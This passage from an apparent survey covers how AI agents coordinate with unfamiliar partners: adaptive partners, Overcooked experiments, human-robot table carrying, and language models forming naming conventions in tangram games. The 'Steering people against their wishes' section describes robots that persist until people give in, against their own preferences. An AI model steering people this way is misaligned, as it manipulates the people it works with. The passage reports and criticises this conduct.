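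*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* deals with partners who move out of sight. The agent has a second memory used only for beliefs about the partner. It learns to predict from its own restricted view what the partner will do in the next few steps, what they tend to do over a longer period, and where they are now and will be later. The simulator provides the correct answers during training, as in LIAM. Gradients from the task reward do not reach this memory, so training cannot make the beliefs less accurate to increase short-term reward.

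This agent averaged 249.0 points with 12 partners it had not trained with in the most open layout, against 165.5 for the best rival. In the hardest of the four layouts, its lead was only 25.4 to 24.0, well within the margin of error. The agent also trained with a more varied set of generated partners than its rivals did, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the belief memory.

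## What if the partner is adapting at the same time?

People learn from the agent they work with. Someone who keeps meeting the ego agent at the onion box may start fetching plates instead, so the agent's behaviour partly causes its partner's. Most of the methods so far assume that the partner keeps to one policy while the agent works it out.

A type can in principle describe a partner who learns, but listing all the types is hard. Such a partner acts on beliefs about the ego agent, so the list needs an entry for everything the partner might believe. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) point out in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that this is circular, because the ego agent's prior has to cover the partner's beliefs about the ego agent, and those beliefs depend on the prior.

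The problem remains even if the agent considers only a short list of settled habits. Suppose the partner in the left-right game copies the ego agent's previous move, and the agent's list contains only left-players and right-players. After a run of lefts, the agent will be sure that it has met a left-player, and after a run of rights, a right-player. A partner whose type changes at random would change independently of the agent, but the evidence about this partner mostly reflects the agent's own recent play.

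### A partner who gives up for good

Loftin and Oliehoek show with a small game how much this can cost. The ego agent chooses left or right, and the partner has a third, safe option:

| | Partner left | Partner right | Partner safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego agent right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The partner is either Lena or Rita. Lena goes left as long as the ego agent always has, but if it ever goes right, she plays safe from then on. Rita does the same with the directions swapped. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

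An ego agent that knew whether its partner was Lena or Rita would earn 2 points a round. Otherwise, it has to choose its first move before it can tell. If it goes left on that move with probability $p$, its long-run average is at most $2p+(1-p)=1+p$ with Lena and $2-p$ with Rita. One of these is always 1.5 or less, so no strategy guarantees more than 1.5 with both. The partner's first move shows who she is, but by then the agent may already have lost her cooperation.

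Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may look unrealistic among people who want to cooperate, but they find it plausible that someone would fall back on a safe second-best option when a partner behaves unexpectedly.

### Partners who always forgive

An obvious remedy is to rule out partners who bear grudges. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner open-ended if, for each fixed action $e$ that the ego agent might adopt,

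$$V(e,\phi\mid h)=\mu_e\quad\text{for every history }h$$

where $\phi$ is the partner's strategy and $V$ is the long-run average payoff. In plain words, the ego agent can make any mistakes it likes. If it then picks one action and sticks to it for ever, it ends up with the same average as if it had done so from the start.

An open-ended partner may still take any length of time to adapt. Earlier learning algorithms with guarantees needed a stricter condition, which Loftin and Oliehoek call flexibility. A partner is flexible if some trial period is long enough to judge an action, whatever has happened before. Some ordinary learners fail this condition, including those that use fictitious play. They respond to how often the other player has chosen each action since the game began. If the ego agent has gone left 100 times and then changes to right, such a partner keeps going left for about another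 100 rounds. After 1,000 lefts, it takes about 1,000 rounds to change. An agent that tried right for 50 rounds would wrongly conclude that right never works.

### The impossibility theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek measure failure by regret, the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned with this partner and what the ego agent's strategy $\pi$ earns:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi,\phi)=\max_{e}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi)$$

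They prove that for any number of actions $N\ge3$ there is a game, with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner with whom

$$\mathcal{R}\;\ge\;\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is an arbitrarily small positive number. As it goes to zero, the bound becomes about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows. The guaranteed loss is small with three actions but about a third of the best possible payoff with ten. A slightly tighter bound in the proof gives 0.08 for three actions and 0.36 for ten.

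The proof uses a game in which the players earn 1 point for choosing the same one of $N$ actions. The partner knows the ego agent's algorithm and starts by acting at random, which gives the agent $1/N$ a round and teaches it nothing. What the partner does next depends on the algorithm:

- If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner waits until it has almost certainly done so. From then on, the partner rewards only the action that the algorithm was least likely to choose, by matching it whenever the agent has just played it. The agent has nearly always settled on something else and keeps earning $1/N$.
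- If the algorithm never stops switching, the partner calculates how long the agent will probably stay with its current action. It acts at random for that long and only then starts to match. The agent nearly always leaves too early, although any action would have paid off with enough patience.

Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two partners to cover algorithms that settle in some runs but not in others. The combined partner's strategy may be impossible to write as a computer program. They leave open whether some program could learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

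The theorem concerns the worst possible partner over unlimited time. That partner has studied the agent's algorithm and gives up shared points to defeat it, which a person working with the agent in a kitchen is unlikely to do. The theorem also covers policies that always play the same action, so it isn't an argument for fixed policies. In practice, it means that a designer has to assume something about how partners adapt.

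Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two assumptions that might make learning possible, though they did not prove that either does. One is that people adapt only when they expect to benefit, and prefer the simpler of two equally good strategies. If Lena is certain that the ego agent will always go left, "always left" earns her as much as her grim trigger and is simpler, so she would choose it. The other is a cognitive hierarchy, in which level-0 players don't adapt, level-1 players respond to level-0 players, and so on up to some limit.

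### Leading and teaching a partner whose rule is known

The problem is much easier if the designer knows how the partner adapts. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, have in mind machines such as an old Mars rover that nobody can reprogram, but whose behaviour the designers of a new rover know. In their example, the team earns these payoffs:

| | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C |
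|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent A | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Ego agent B | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Ego agent C | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Both players have been choosing A, and the partner always plays the best response to the ego agent's last move. If the ego agent jumps straight to C, the team earns 0 in the next round and 40 from then on. If it goes through B, the team earns 10, then 33, then 40 from then on. Compared with earning 40 every round, the gradual route loses 37 points and the jump loses 40. By the third round, the gradual route has earned 83 points in total, compared with 75 for staying at A.

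The best route depends on the partner's memory. If the partner responds to the ego agent's last three moves, the jump becomes better, because the ego agent would have to repeat each step of the gradual route several times. Stone and colleagues put the advantage at 11 points, but calculated from their payoffs, it is 1 point. They find the best route by working backwards from the best outcome. This is quick when the partner remembers one move, but the problem is NP-hard for longer memories. In the time their program took to solve a game with 60 actions per player when the partner remembered one move, it could handle only four actions per player when the partner remembered five.

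The ego agent can also influence a learner by teaching it. Suppose the players take turns choosing among options whose average payoffs, known only to the ego agent, are 10, 9 and 5, and the partner can choose only between the last two. The partner has seen the 9-point option yield 6 and the 5-point option yield 7, so it prefers the worse one. With one round left, if the ego agent takes the 10-point option, the partner will choose the 5-point option, for an expected team total of 15. If the ego agent demonstrates the 9-point option instead, and the result has a better than even chance of changing the partner's mind, the expected total is more than 16.

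Stone and colleagues prove that the ego agent should never demonstrate the worst option, and should never teach when the partner is already about to make the better choice. A demonstration loses points immediately and helps only through the partner's later choices. In one of their examples, teaching is worthwhile with two rounds left but not with one.

### Estimating how willing a person is to adapt

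When the partner is a person, the designer doesn't know the partner's learning rule. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, reduce this uncertainty to one number. In their task, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table through a door, and either can face the door. The job goes better if the robot does, because it has a sensor at the front, but the person doesn't know this.

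In their bounded-memory adaptation model, the person looks back over the last $k$ steps. If the robot has been following a different strategy, the person switches to it with probability $\alpha$, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. The robot starts with equal probabilities for $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and updates them with Bayes' rule. Its estimate of the probability that the person will switch is therefore 0.5 at first, 0.25 after one refusal and 0.17 after two. It plans with these beliefs, taking into account what it will learn later. The robot starts by turning the table its own way and gives in once it is confident that the person won't.

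Adaptability thus takes the place of the type. The person's strategy may change, but the tendency to change stays fixed.

In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that they remembered only one step ($k = 1$). In 23% of cases, the person and the robot went back and forth, like pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. When people returned to their original strategy, the robot mistook this for copying its previous move and judged them adaptable. The main trial therefore used $k = 3$.

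That trial was online, with videos of the robot, and the analysis covers 69 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. All of them initially preferred the strategy that was worse for the robot. Each worked with one of three robots: a fixed robot that always kept to its own strategy, a cross-trained robot that learned the person's preference by swapping roles, or a mutually adaptive robot that used the model. With the adaptive robot, 57% of people changed to the better strategy, compared with 26% with the cross-trained robot (p = .036). Everyone changed with the fixed robot, because they could not finish otherwise, but they rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive one (p = .048). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between those two robots.

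If only the final position of the table mattered, the fixed robot would be better. The adaptive robot gives up some of that performance to gain trust, but the evidence that it does gain trust is weak.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also expected that people who did not adapt would come to trust the robot more over repeated trials and then become more willing to adapt, but a study with 43 people did not support this. In another study, with 58 people, those who had not adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to give way when crossing a hallway with the robot. This supports treating adaptability as a trait that lasts at least from one task to the next. The model allows people to adapt only by adopting the robot's strategy. Nikolaidis's thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, extends the approach to people who adjust to the robot without copying it.

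### Partners who can follow only some conventions

What a partner can follow depends on the conventions it knows as well as its willingness. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, compare this to two strangers who speak overlapping sets of languages. An agent trained with partners who each speak one language learns to answer in whichever language it hears first, even if both speakers know a better one. These agents cannot discuss which convention to use, as people might, so they have to try different ones.

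ConventionPlay borrows the cognitive hierarchy that Loftin had proposed with Oliehoek:

1. Train agents by self-play and group them into conventions according to how well they score with one another. These are the level-0 partners, and each follows one convention.
2. Draw random subsets of the conventions, always more than one but never all. For each subset, train a level-1 partner that can adapt to those conventions only.
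3. Train the ego agent, a recurrent network, with partners from both levels.

The ego agent cannot tell at first whether its partner is rigid or could switch to something better, so training rewards it for finding out. Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in a 20-round matching game, a game in which agents try to meet at one of six landmarks, and Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object with a sequence of tools. The table gives normalised returns for the versions in which every convention has a different value. The best competing method varies between cases.

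| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Landmarks | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Sriraman and colleagues report a typical gain of 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of no more than 5% with fixed ones. But the loss can be somewhat larger. When only some of the conventions in Task-Relay differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, about 9% below the best rival's 81.3.

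The loss comes from probing. In the matching game, when the partner was committed to the worst convention, most rival agents adopted it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six. In Task-Relay, the rivals scored very low with adaptive partners for a different reason. Both agents had learned to follow, so each repeated harmless actions while waiting for the other to commit.

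The method needs a task with a manageable number of distinct conventions, and it recognises them only by their scores. All the test partners were simulated.

### Training level by level

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use a similar hierarchy in *NestRL* and test the result with people. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks can make any of three salads, but each salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen. Each level-0 partner is a hand-written program that always makes the same salad. Level-1 partners train with these programs and learn to follow. The researchers then freeze the level-1 partners and train the level-2 ego agent with them. Every agent plays five short episodes in a row with the same partner, and most agents, including NestRL's, can use what happened in an earlier episode.

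Freezing the lower level keeps the two sides from inventing a private code. Agents that learned simultaneously succeeded in 100% of episodes with the partners they had trained with, but in 18.75% with other partners. Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training produces no such codes, but the proof assumes that one policy can be a best response to every lower-level partner at once. This assumption fails in the left-right game, where no policy can match both a left-player and a right-player in the opening round.

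To separate the effect of the training from that of the network, they trained six kinds of agent in two ways. The table shows how often each succeeded with new adaptive partners.

| Agent | Trained with level-0 partners | Trained with level-1 partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Recurrent network without a partner model | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
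| LIAM with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI, which learns an embedding from the previous episode | 44% | 68% |

Every agent did better after training with adaptive partners, and NestRL's own network was not the best, so the choice of training partners evidently mattered more than the design of the network. The rival agents could cook, since they had succeeded about 95% of the time with level-0 partners. Their problem was that agents trained only with stubborn programs wait to see what the other cook does, and level-1 partners wait too. The NestRL agent committed to a salad first in 79.6% of the episodes in which somebody put an ingredient on the plate, compared with 23% to 46% for the agents with the usual training.

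In a larger kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two of them. The NestRL agent learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it. If the partner could use it, the partner fetched one of its own ingredients after a median of 12 steps, and otherwise after 29. The agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for rivals with their usual training. (Biswas and colleagues did not give the rivals nested training here.)

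The agent seldom recovered from a wrong probe within an episode. When the partner could not use the ingredient, the agent switched in 61% of cases, and only 21% of those episodes succeeded. But its first pick was suitable 87% of the time. An agent that guessed at random in the first of five episodes and remembered the answer afterwards would also reach 87%, so much of the adaptation probably happens between episodes.

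The trial with people used the smaller kitchen. Each of 25 participants played ten episodes with the NestRL agent and ten with PACE, trained in its usual way. Teams delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). NestRL's success rate rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed roughly flat, and the difference in slope was significant (p = .008). The simulated results suggest that nested training would have helped PACE too, so the trial is better evidence for the training method than for the NestRL network.

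### A language model in the same kitchen

Biswas and colleagues also gave the ego agent's role to GPT-6.1, a language model from OpenAI, without training it in the game. In this setup, a form of in-context adaptation, the model received a description of the kitchen and a summary of earlier episodes with the same partner. It then chose actions such as "pick up" or "wait", which a separate program carried out.

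With level-0 partners, it succeeded every time in both kitchens. With adaptive partners who could make every salad, it only had to pick one and let the partner follow, and it succeeded in 89% of episodes, compared with 82% for NestRL. When the partners could make only some of the salads, its success rate fell to 33%, compared with 77% for NestRL.

That average doesn't show how clearly the language model improved, from succeeding in 16% of first episodes to 46% of fifth episodes (p < .0001). It was learning what its partner could do, whereas Jing and colleagues found flat learning curves with much smaller transformers. Its success rate in fifth episodes was still well below NestRL's average, but NestRL had one advantage, because it had practised in this kitchen with partners from the same training procedure. The language model could cook, and it could lead a partner who was able to follow,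 but it was slow to discover that a partner could not follow.

### When to lead and when to follow

Leading is worthwhile when a better convention exists, the partner is likely to follow, and enough time remains to benefit. The stubborn and flexible cooks make this exact. Fetching plates earns 10 points a round with either cook. Swapping jobs earns 15 a round with the flexible one, after a first round that earns nothing. Suppose $n$ rounds remain and the cook is flexible with probability $q$. Trying onions for up to two rounds, and going back to plates if the cook turns out to be stubborn, is better on average when

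$$15(n-1)\,q+10(n-2)(1-q)>10n,\qquad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{4}{n+1}$$

With 20 rounds left, a 19% chance that the cook is flexible is enough to justify leading, but with five rounds left, the chance must be at least 67%. An agent in a short encounter should therefore mostly follow its partner.

When the conventions are equally good, leading helps in a different way, by stopping the partners from waiting for each other. One of them has to choose a salad, but it matters little which one. In NestRL's smaller kitchen, the success rate was 88.7% when the agent committed first and 83.1% when its partner did, but the difference was not significant. This comparison excludes episodes in which nobody put anything on the plate, which is where the harm from mutual waiting would appear. Two agents that both insist on leading would also get stuck, so an agent that can lead still has to notice when its partner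 is already leading.

### Steering people against their wishes

A robot that leads may override what its partner wants. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) study a person and a robot who jointly control the robot's movements. They acknowledge that the robot guides people "sometimes against the human's own preference".

The defence is that the robot may know something its partner doesn't. The only reason the person carrying the table had to care which way the robot faced was a mistaken idea of which was easier. The experimenters had encouraged that idea by telling people that the table was already turned slightly towards the worse position. This is a preference about how to do the task, and most people would probably give it up if they knew about the sensor, but the robot could simply tell them about it.

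The defence is weaker when people disagree about the goal. In the table-carrying model, the robot's reward depends only on the table's final position, so a person's preference counts only if they refuse to give way. A robot that used the same model to steer people from tomato soup to onion soup would override the preference of anyone willing to adapt and give way only to people who refused. It would also count people as adaptable if they gave in for another reason. Several participants in the table trial thought HERB had been programmed to move only one way or could not move backwards, and had not necessarily come to prefer its strategy.

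Trust ratings don't settle the matter, because people can trust a robot that never persuaded them and only persisted until they gave in. A more direct remedy is to include the person's preference in the reward. If swapping jobs earns the team 5 more points a round but the partner's dislike of the new job subtracts 6, the agent should not push for the swap, however likely the partner is to go along. The agent then has to estimate that dislike, which it can't do from compliance alone.

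## Can people and language models settle on shared conventions?

Most of the agents described so far coordinate through actions such as fetching an onion. Language models can also coordinate by talking. The names partners use for things are conventions too, because a name works only if both partners use it the same way.

Psychologists use repeated reference games to study how pairs settle on names. Two people see the same abstract figures, often tangrams, which are made of simple geometric shapes. One person, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. The same figures keep coming up, and the pair usually learns after each attempt whether the matcher was right. A director might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". Within three to six repetitions, "martini" is enough, although someone who missed the earlier rounds often can't tell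 which figure it refers to.

The short names that two people develop for figures are specific to that pair. In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, speakers went back to long descriptions when a new listener replaced the old one after six rounds, then shortened them again. Practice alone does not explain this shortening, since people who repeatedly describe figures for an imagined future listener do not get briefer.

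### A prior for everyone and a posterior for each partner

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain these findings with a hierarchical Bayesian model. Partner $k$ has a private dictionary $\phi_k$, which links words to figures, and $\Theta$ describes how dictionaries vary across the community. After observing the record $D_k$ of play with that partner, the speaker updates both:

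$$P(\phi_k,\Theta\mid D_k)\;\propto\;P(D_k\mid\phi_k)\,P(\phi_k\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

The model combines a general picture of people with online adaptation. $\Theta$ supplies the prior for a stranger, as a fixed human model might, but it also changes as the speaker meets more people, while $\phi_k$ adapts to the individual.

Suppose "martini" could mean either of two figures, and the speaker at first considers every split of opinion in the community equally likely. Once one partner has clearly used the word for the first figure, the speaker is nearly certain what that partner means by it. But the probability that the next partner will use it the same way is only 2/3. It rises to 3/4 after two partners who agree and to 4/5 after three. The speaker should therefore be more careful with a new partner than with a familiar one, but less so as more partners agree.

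Caution makes messages longer because the speaker weighs clarity against effort:

$$U(u;o,\phi_k)=(1-w)\,\log L(o\mid u,\phi_k)-w\,c(u)$$

Here $L$ is the probability that a listener with dictionary $\phi_k$ picks figure $o$ after hearing message $u$, $c(u)$ is the length of the message, and $w$ sets how much length matters. In one simulation, the speaker has two words that each have a 55% chance of meaning the right figure to the listener. One word misleads the listener 45% of the time. Using both reduces that to 20%, while the listener understands 30% of the time and otherwise hears a contradiction and has to guess. The listener picks the right figure 55% of the time either way, but the logarithm penalises a confident mistake far more than a guess, so the second word is worth the extra length. If each word had a 95% chance of being right, the second would reduce the risk of misleading the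 listener only from 5% to 0.25%, and a single word would soon be the better choice.

Hawkins and colleagues tested the model's predictions with 92 people in groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with every other member of the group, using the same four tangrams. Messages became roughly 17% shorter with each repetition and 54% longer when the partner changed (percentages converted from the analysis's logarithmic scale). The opening descriptions also became about 18% shorter from one partner to the next. Speakers therefore distinguished between partners, since they went back to longer messages with a new one, but they also carried something over from earlier partners, since their opening descriptions got shorter.

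### People and GPT-5 on ten tangrams

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, February 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of copies of GPT-5, and mixed pairs. Unlike the transformers trained on recorded games, GPT-5 had no special training for the task. Each pair played 50 turns, describing each of ten tangrams five times. The partners swapped roles after every turn and saw whether the matcher had chosen correctly, but they could not discuss a description. The analysis covers 109 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person.

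| Pair | Accuracy, first ten turns | Accuracy, last ten turns | Words per description at the end | Word overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% (reached by turn 40) | 56 | About twice the human figure |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 | 0.30 |

Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two successive descriptions of a figure share, divided by the total number of distinct words in the two. People started with 20 words per description and GPT-5 pairs with 58, and only the people became much briefer. The GPT-5 pairs still learned from experience, as they began no better than the mixed pairs and were almost perfect by the fourth set of ten.

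The mixed pairs had several handicaps. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. When people worked with each other, 68% of their descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater". Only 5% of descriptions by GPT-5 pairs were pure analogies, and the rest mostly listed shapes and angles. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, it reused its earlier wording no more after a success than after a failure (p = .307). In every other combination of director and matcher, the director reused more of their earlier wording after a success.

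In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove these handicaps with a prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. The mixed pairs' descriptions then matched those of human pairs in length and style, and the model reused successful wording more. The mixed pairs were slightly more accurate than with the original prompt (p = .04), but their accuracy (p < .001) and word overlap (p = .004) stayed well below those of human pairs. Copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well together, although the researchers had developed the prompt on games between copies of the model.

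Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need similar ways of interpreting the figures. If a person sees a dancer where the model sees a bird, a short label will mislead one of them even if both use it sensibly. The researchers inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not measure what each partner saw. The conclusion fits the familiar gap between self-play and cross-play, because two copies of GPT-5 have the same habits of description.

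### Why the models do not become briefer

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, had found that pairs of models got worse with practice. Pairs matched pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds. The partners could chat freely, and the same partner directed every round. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%, while pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model added unnecessary details to descriptions that had already worked, and in later rounds it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order.

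Zeng and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the pairs finished between 92% and 100%, but the researchers ran each setting at most twice. Pairs that combined GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 finished between 8% and 63%, also in at most two runs each.

Members of both teams then investigated why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. They prompted the models either to be informative but concise or, explicitly, to shorten their descriptions from round to round. With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 averaged 710. The second cut these figures by 63% and 76%, respectively. By the last round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words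 per basket and was 97.5% accurate.

Accuracy was high under both prompts, so the earlier decline was not inevitable. The agents in this experiment also received the pictures from previous rounds, which the first study had withheld, and this probably helped them match old descriptions to the right baskets. The prompts differed in more than the instruction to be brief, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that instruction. It does show that these models could produce short, stable names but did not infer unprompted that a shared history made short names sufficient.

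People have a reason to be brief, because typing takes effort. In the formula above, GPT-5 behaves roughly as if $w$ were zero. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, added the missing cost by training Gemma-3-12B, a smaller open model, as a director:

1. Simulate games in which the director proposes four descriptions of each target and a listener model makes a guess from each.
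2. Take the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and mark it as better than any that was longer or failed.
3. Train the director to prefer the better descriptions.

The trained model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Training for success alone made messages 7% longer over a game, and training for brevity alone made the model harder to understand. The people only listened, so the trial did not test whether the model could adopt names that a person introduced.

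People may do much of the adapting in ordinary use. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites evidence that users move towards the wording of one company's language models about as fast as people move towards each other's. Zeng and colleagues also describe a puzzle experiment in which people adopted GPT-4.1's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

### Shared words without shared history

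Two copies of a model may use the same words for a figure because each would describe it that way to anyone. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by comparing 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs. Each board held 20 tangram pieces. A correct guess earned one point, and a wrong guess lost two.

The agents succeeded in 95.03% of rounds and people in 99.79%. However, each piece had a two-letter label, which the agents used instead of a mouse click, and a session ended as soon as an agent revealed a label to its partner. All 45 sessions ended this way, and exactly 45 rounds failed. The failures are probably those final rounds, so they are weak evidence of how well the agents recognised the pieces.

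Agents took 2.03 turns per success both in the first 20 rounds and over the whole session. People took 3.93 turns in the first 20 rounds and averaged 2.56 over the session, which implies about 2.1 in the later rounds. The agents had little room to improve on this measure, because each success takes at least two turns, a description and a guess. Word counts are a better measure of how much each group adapted. From the first mention of a piece to the second, people's descriptions shrank from 29 words to 15, while the agents' shrank only from 72 to 69.

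To separate a shared history from a shared style, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs out of the transcripts:

1. Take a round from one real pair.
2. Find a round from another pair with the same target at a similar point in the session, preferring rounds with the same outcome and a similar number of turns.
3. Combine the two, and measure how much wording the speakers have in common.

Both speakers in an artificial pair have experience of the target, but they gained it separately. If partners build their names together, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones. For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For agents running on the same model, 97.9% of turns in real pairs contained shared wording, compared with 98.2% in artificial pairs.

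The control shows that overlap between copies of a model is poor evidence of a convention, including the high overlap that Jones and colleagues found. It does not prove that the agents formed no conventions. Agents wrote about 59 words a turn and people about 7, so almost any two agent descriptions would have something in common, and the measure had no room to rise. Each piece also came up fewer than twice per agent session on average, compared with almost four times for people. In the study by Jones and colleagues, accuracy rose from 56% to 99%, which shows that GPT-5 can use feedback from earlier rounds. Replacing one copy with a fresh one mid-game would show how much of that learning was specific to the partner.

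Other models have shown a similar pattern. *TRACE* (2026) summarises Zhao and Conwell's test of GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of models formed no comparable conventions.

### Agreeing on how to read a map

Conventions matter in joint planning as well as in naming. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models 6 × 6 mazes to solve. In the paired version, two agents each saw about half the squares and had to agree on every move. In the solo version, one agent received both half-maps and had to combine them without a partner.

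Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in both systems, so the agents did not notice the mismatch immediately. Both systems work equally well, like left and right in the earlier matching game.

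OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did better together when o3 spoke first. They averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, where the score is the share of the shortest route that the agents covered and a perfect solution earns 1. When o3 opened, it defined coordinates and asked for the missing squares, but when it spoke second, it partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's looser style. Following a partner's convention is often sensible, but this one was worse than o3's own.

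Two weaker agents also did substantially better when o3 wrote just the first message of their game. The longer the weaker agents had been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. Because o3 had seen only half the maze, its opening message could not give away the route, so most of the benefit probably came from setting clear terms.

### Acting on what the agent knows

To work with a partner over time, an agent must do the task, keep track of the partner, and change its behaviour based on what it has learned. A single score may not distinguish these abilities. The solo mazes measure the ability to do the task. The naming games mostly test whether models change their behaviour, because the models had the record of earlier rounds in their input and still wrote at length. Keeping track of a partner becomes harder in longer relationships. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*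 (2026) examines whether agreements between a user and an agent survive when the agent condenses a conversation for storage and retrieves it in a later session.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, measured the step from knowledge to action directly. Their BayesBeliefAgent plays a burrito-making version of Overcooked. A language model, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chooses skills such as chopping or washing plates, and a separate program tracks which skill $\psi$ the partner is using:

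$$b_t(\psi)\;\propto\;b_{t'}(\psi)\prod_{l=t'+1}^{t}\pi_{\text{low}}(a^p_l\mid\tau_l,\psi)$$

Here $b_{t'}$ is the belief at the start of the current stretch of play, $a^p_l$ is the partner's action at step $l$, and $\tau_l$ is what the agent has seen so far. The agent does not know how its partner carries out each skill, so it uses its own way of doing so, $\pi_{\text{low}}$. When the partner finishes a skill, the program resets the belief according to how often the partner has used each skill, adding one to every count so that none starts at zero.

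The agent interrupts its own skill only if it has given the same partner skill a probability of at least 0.65 for three updates and the partner's recent actions have a combined probability below 0.04 under that skill. For example, suppose the agent believes with probability 0.90 that the partner is washing plates and 0.10 that they are chopping. The partner then makes a move with probability 0.02 under washing and 0.60 under chopping. The probability under washing is below the 0.04 threshold, the agent's belief in chopping rises to 0.77, and the language model chooses a new skill.

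The rule can miss a more gradual change. If each of three moves has probability 0.25 under washing and 0.75 under chopping, the belief in washing falls from 0.90 to 0.25 without an interruption. By the time the combined probability drops below 0.04, the agent is no longer confident enough in washing for the rule to apply.

Goel and colleagues compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, a language-model planner that does not interrupt a skill when its partner changes course. In the most open kitchen, the two identified the partner's skill about equally well, in 79% and 78% of cases. But even when they identified it correctly, 41% of ProAgent's choices failed to complement what the partner was doing, compared with 20% of BayesBeliefAgent's. The gap was narrower in a ring-shaped kitchen (38% versus 28%) and narrower still in one where the cooks depended closely on each other (47% versus 42%).

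The researchers also tested telling the language model about the belief separately from using the belief to interrupt the model. The table shows average rewards in the open kitchen with GPT-4o.

| Partners' preferred jobs | Both | Interruption only | Belief in the prompt only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plating and washing | 1,533 | 1,405 | 1,190 | 1,080 |
| Chopping and cooking rice | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 |
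| Fetching mushrooms and rice | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,110 | 1,015 |

Interruption alone did better than the prompt alone in all three rows, though scores varied widely between runs and the pattern was less regular in the ring-shaped kitchen. Replanning at regular intervals scored 1,490 with the first group of partners, almost as much as the full method, but it took 43 interruptions an episode instead of two. The posterior was mainly useful there for deciding when replanning was worthwhile.

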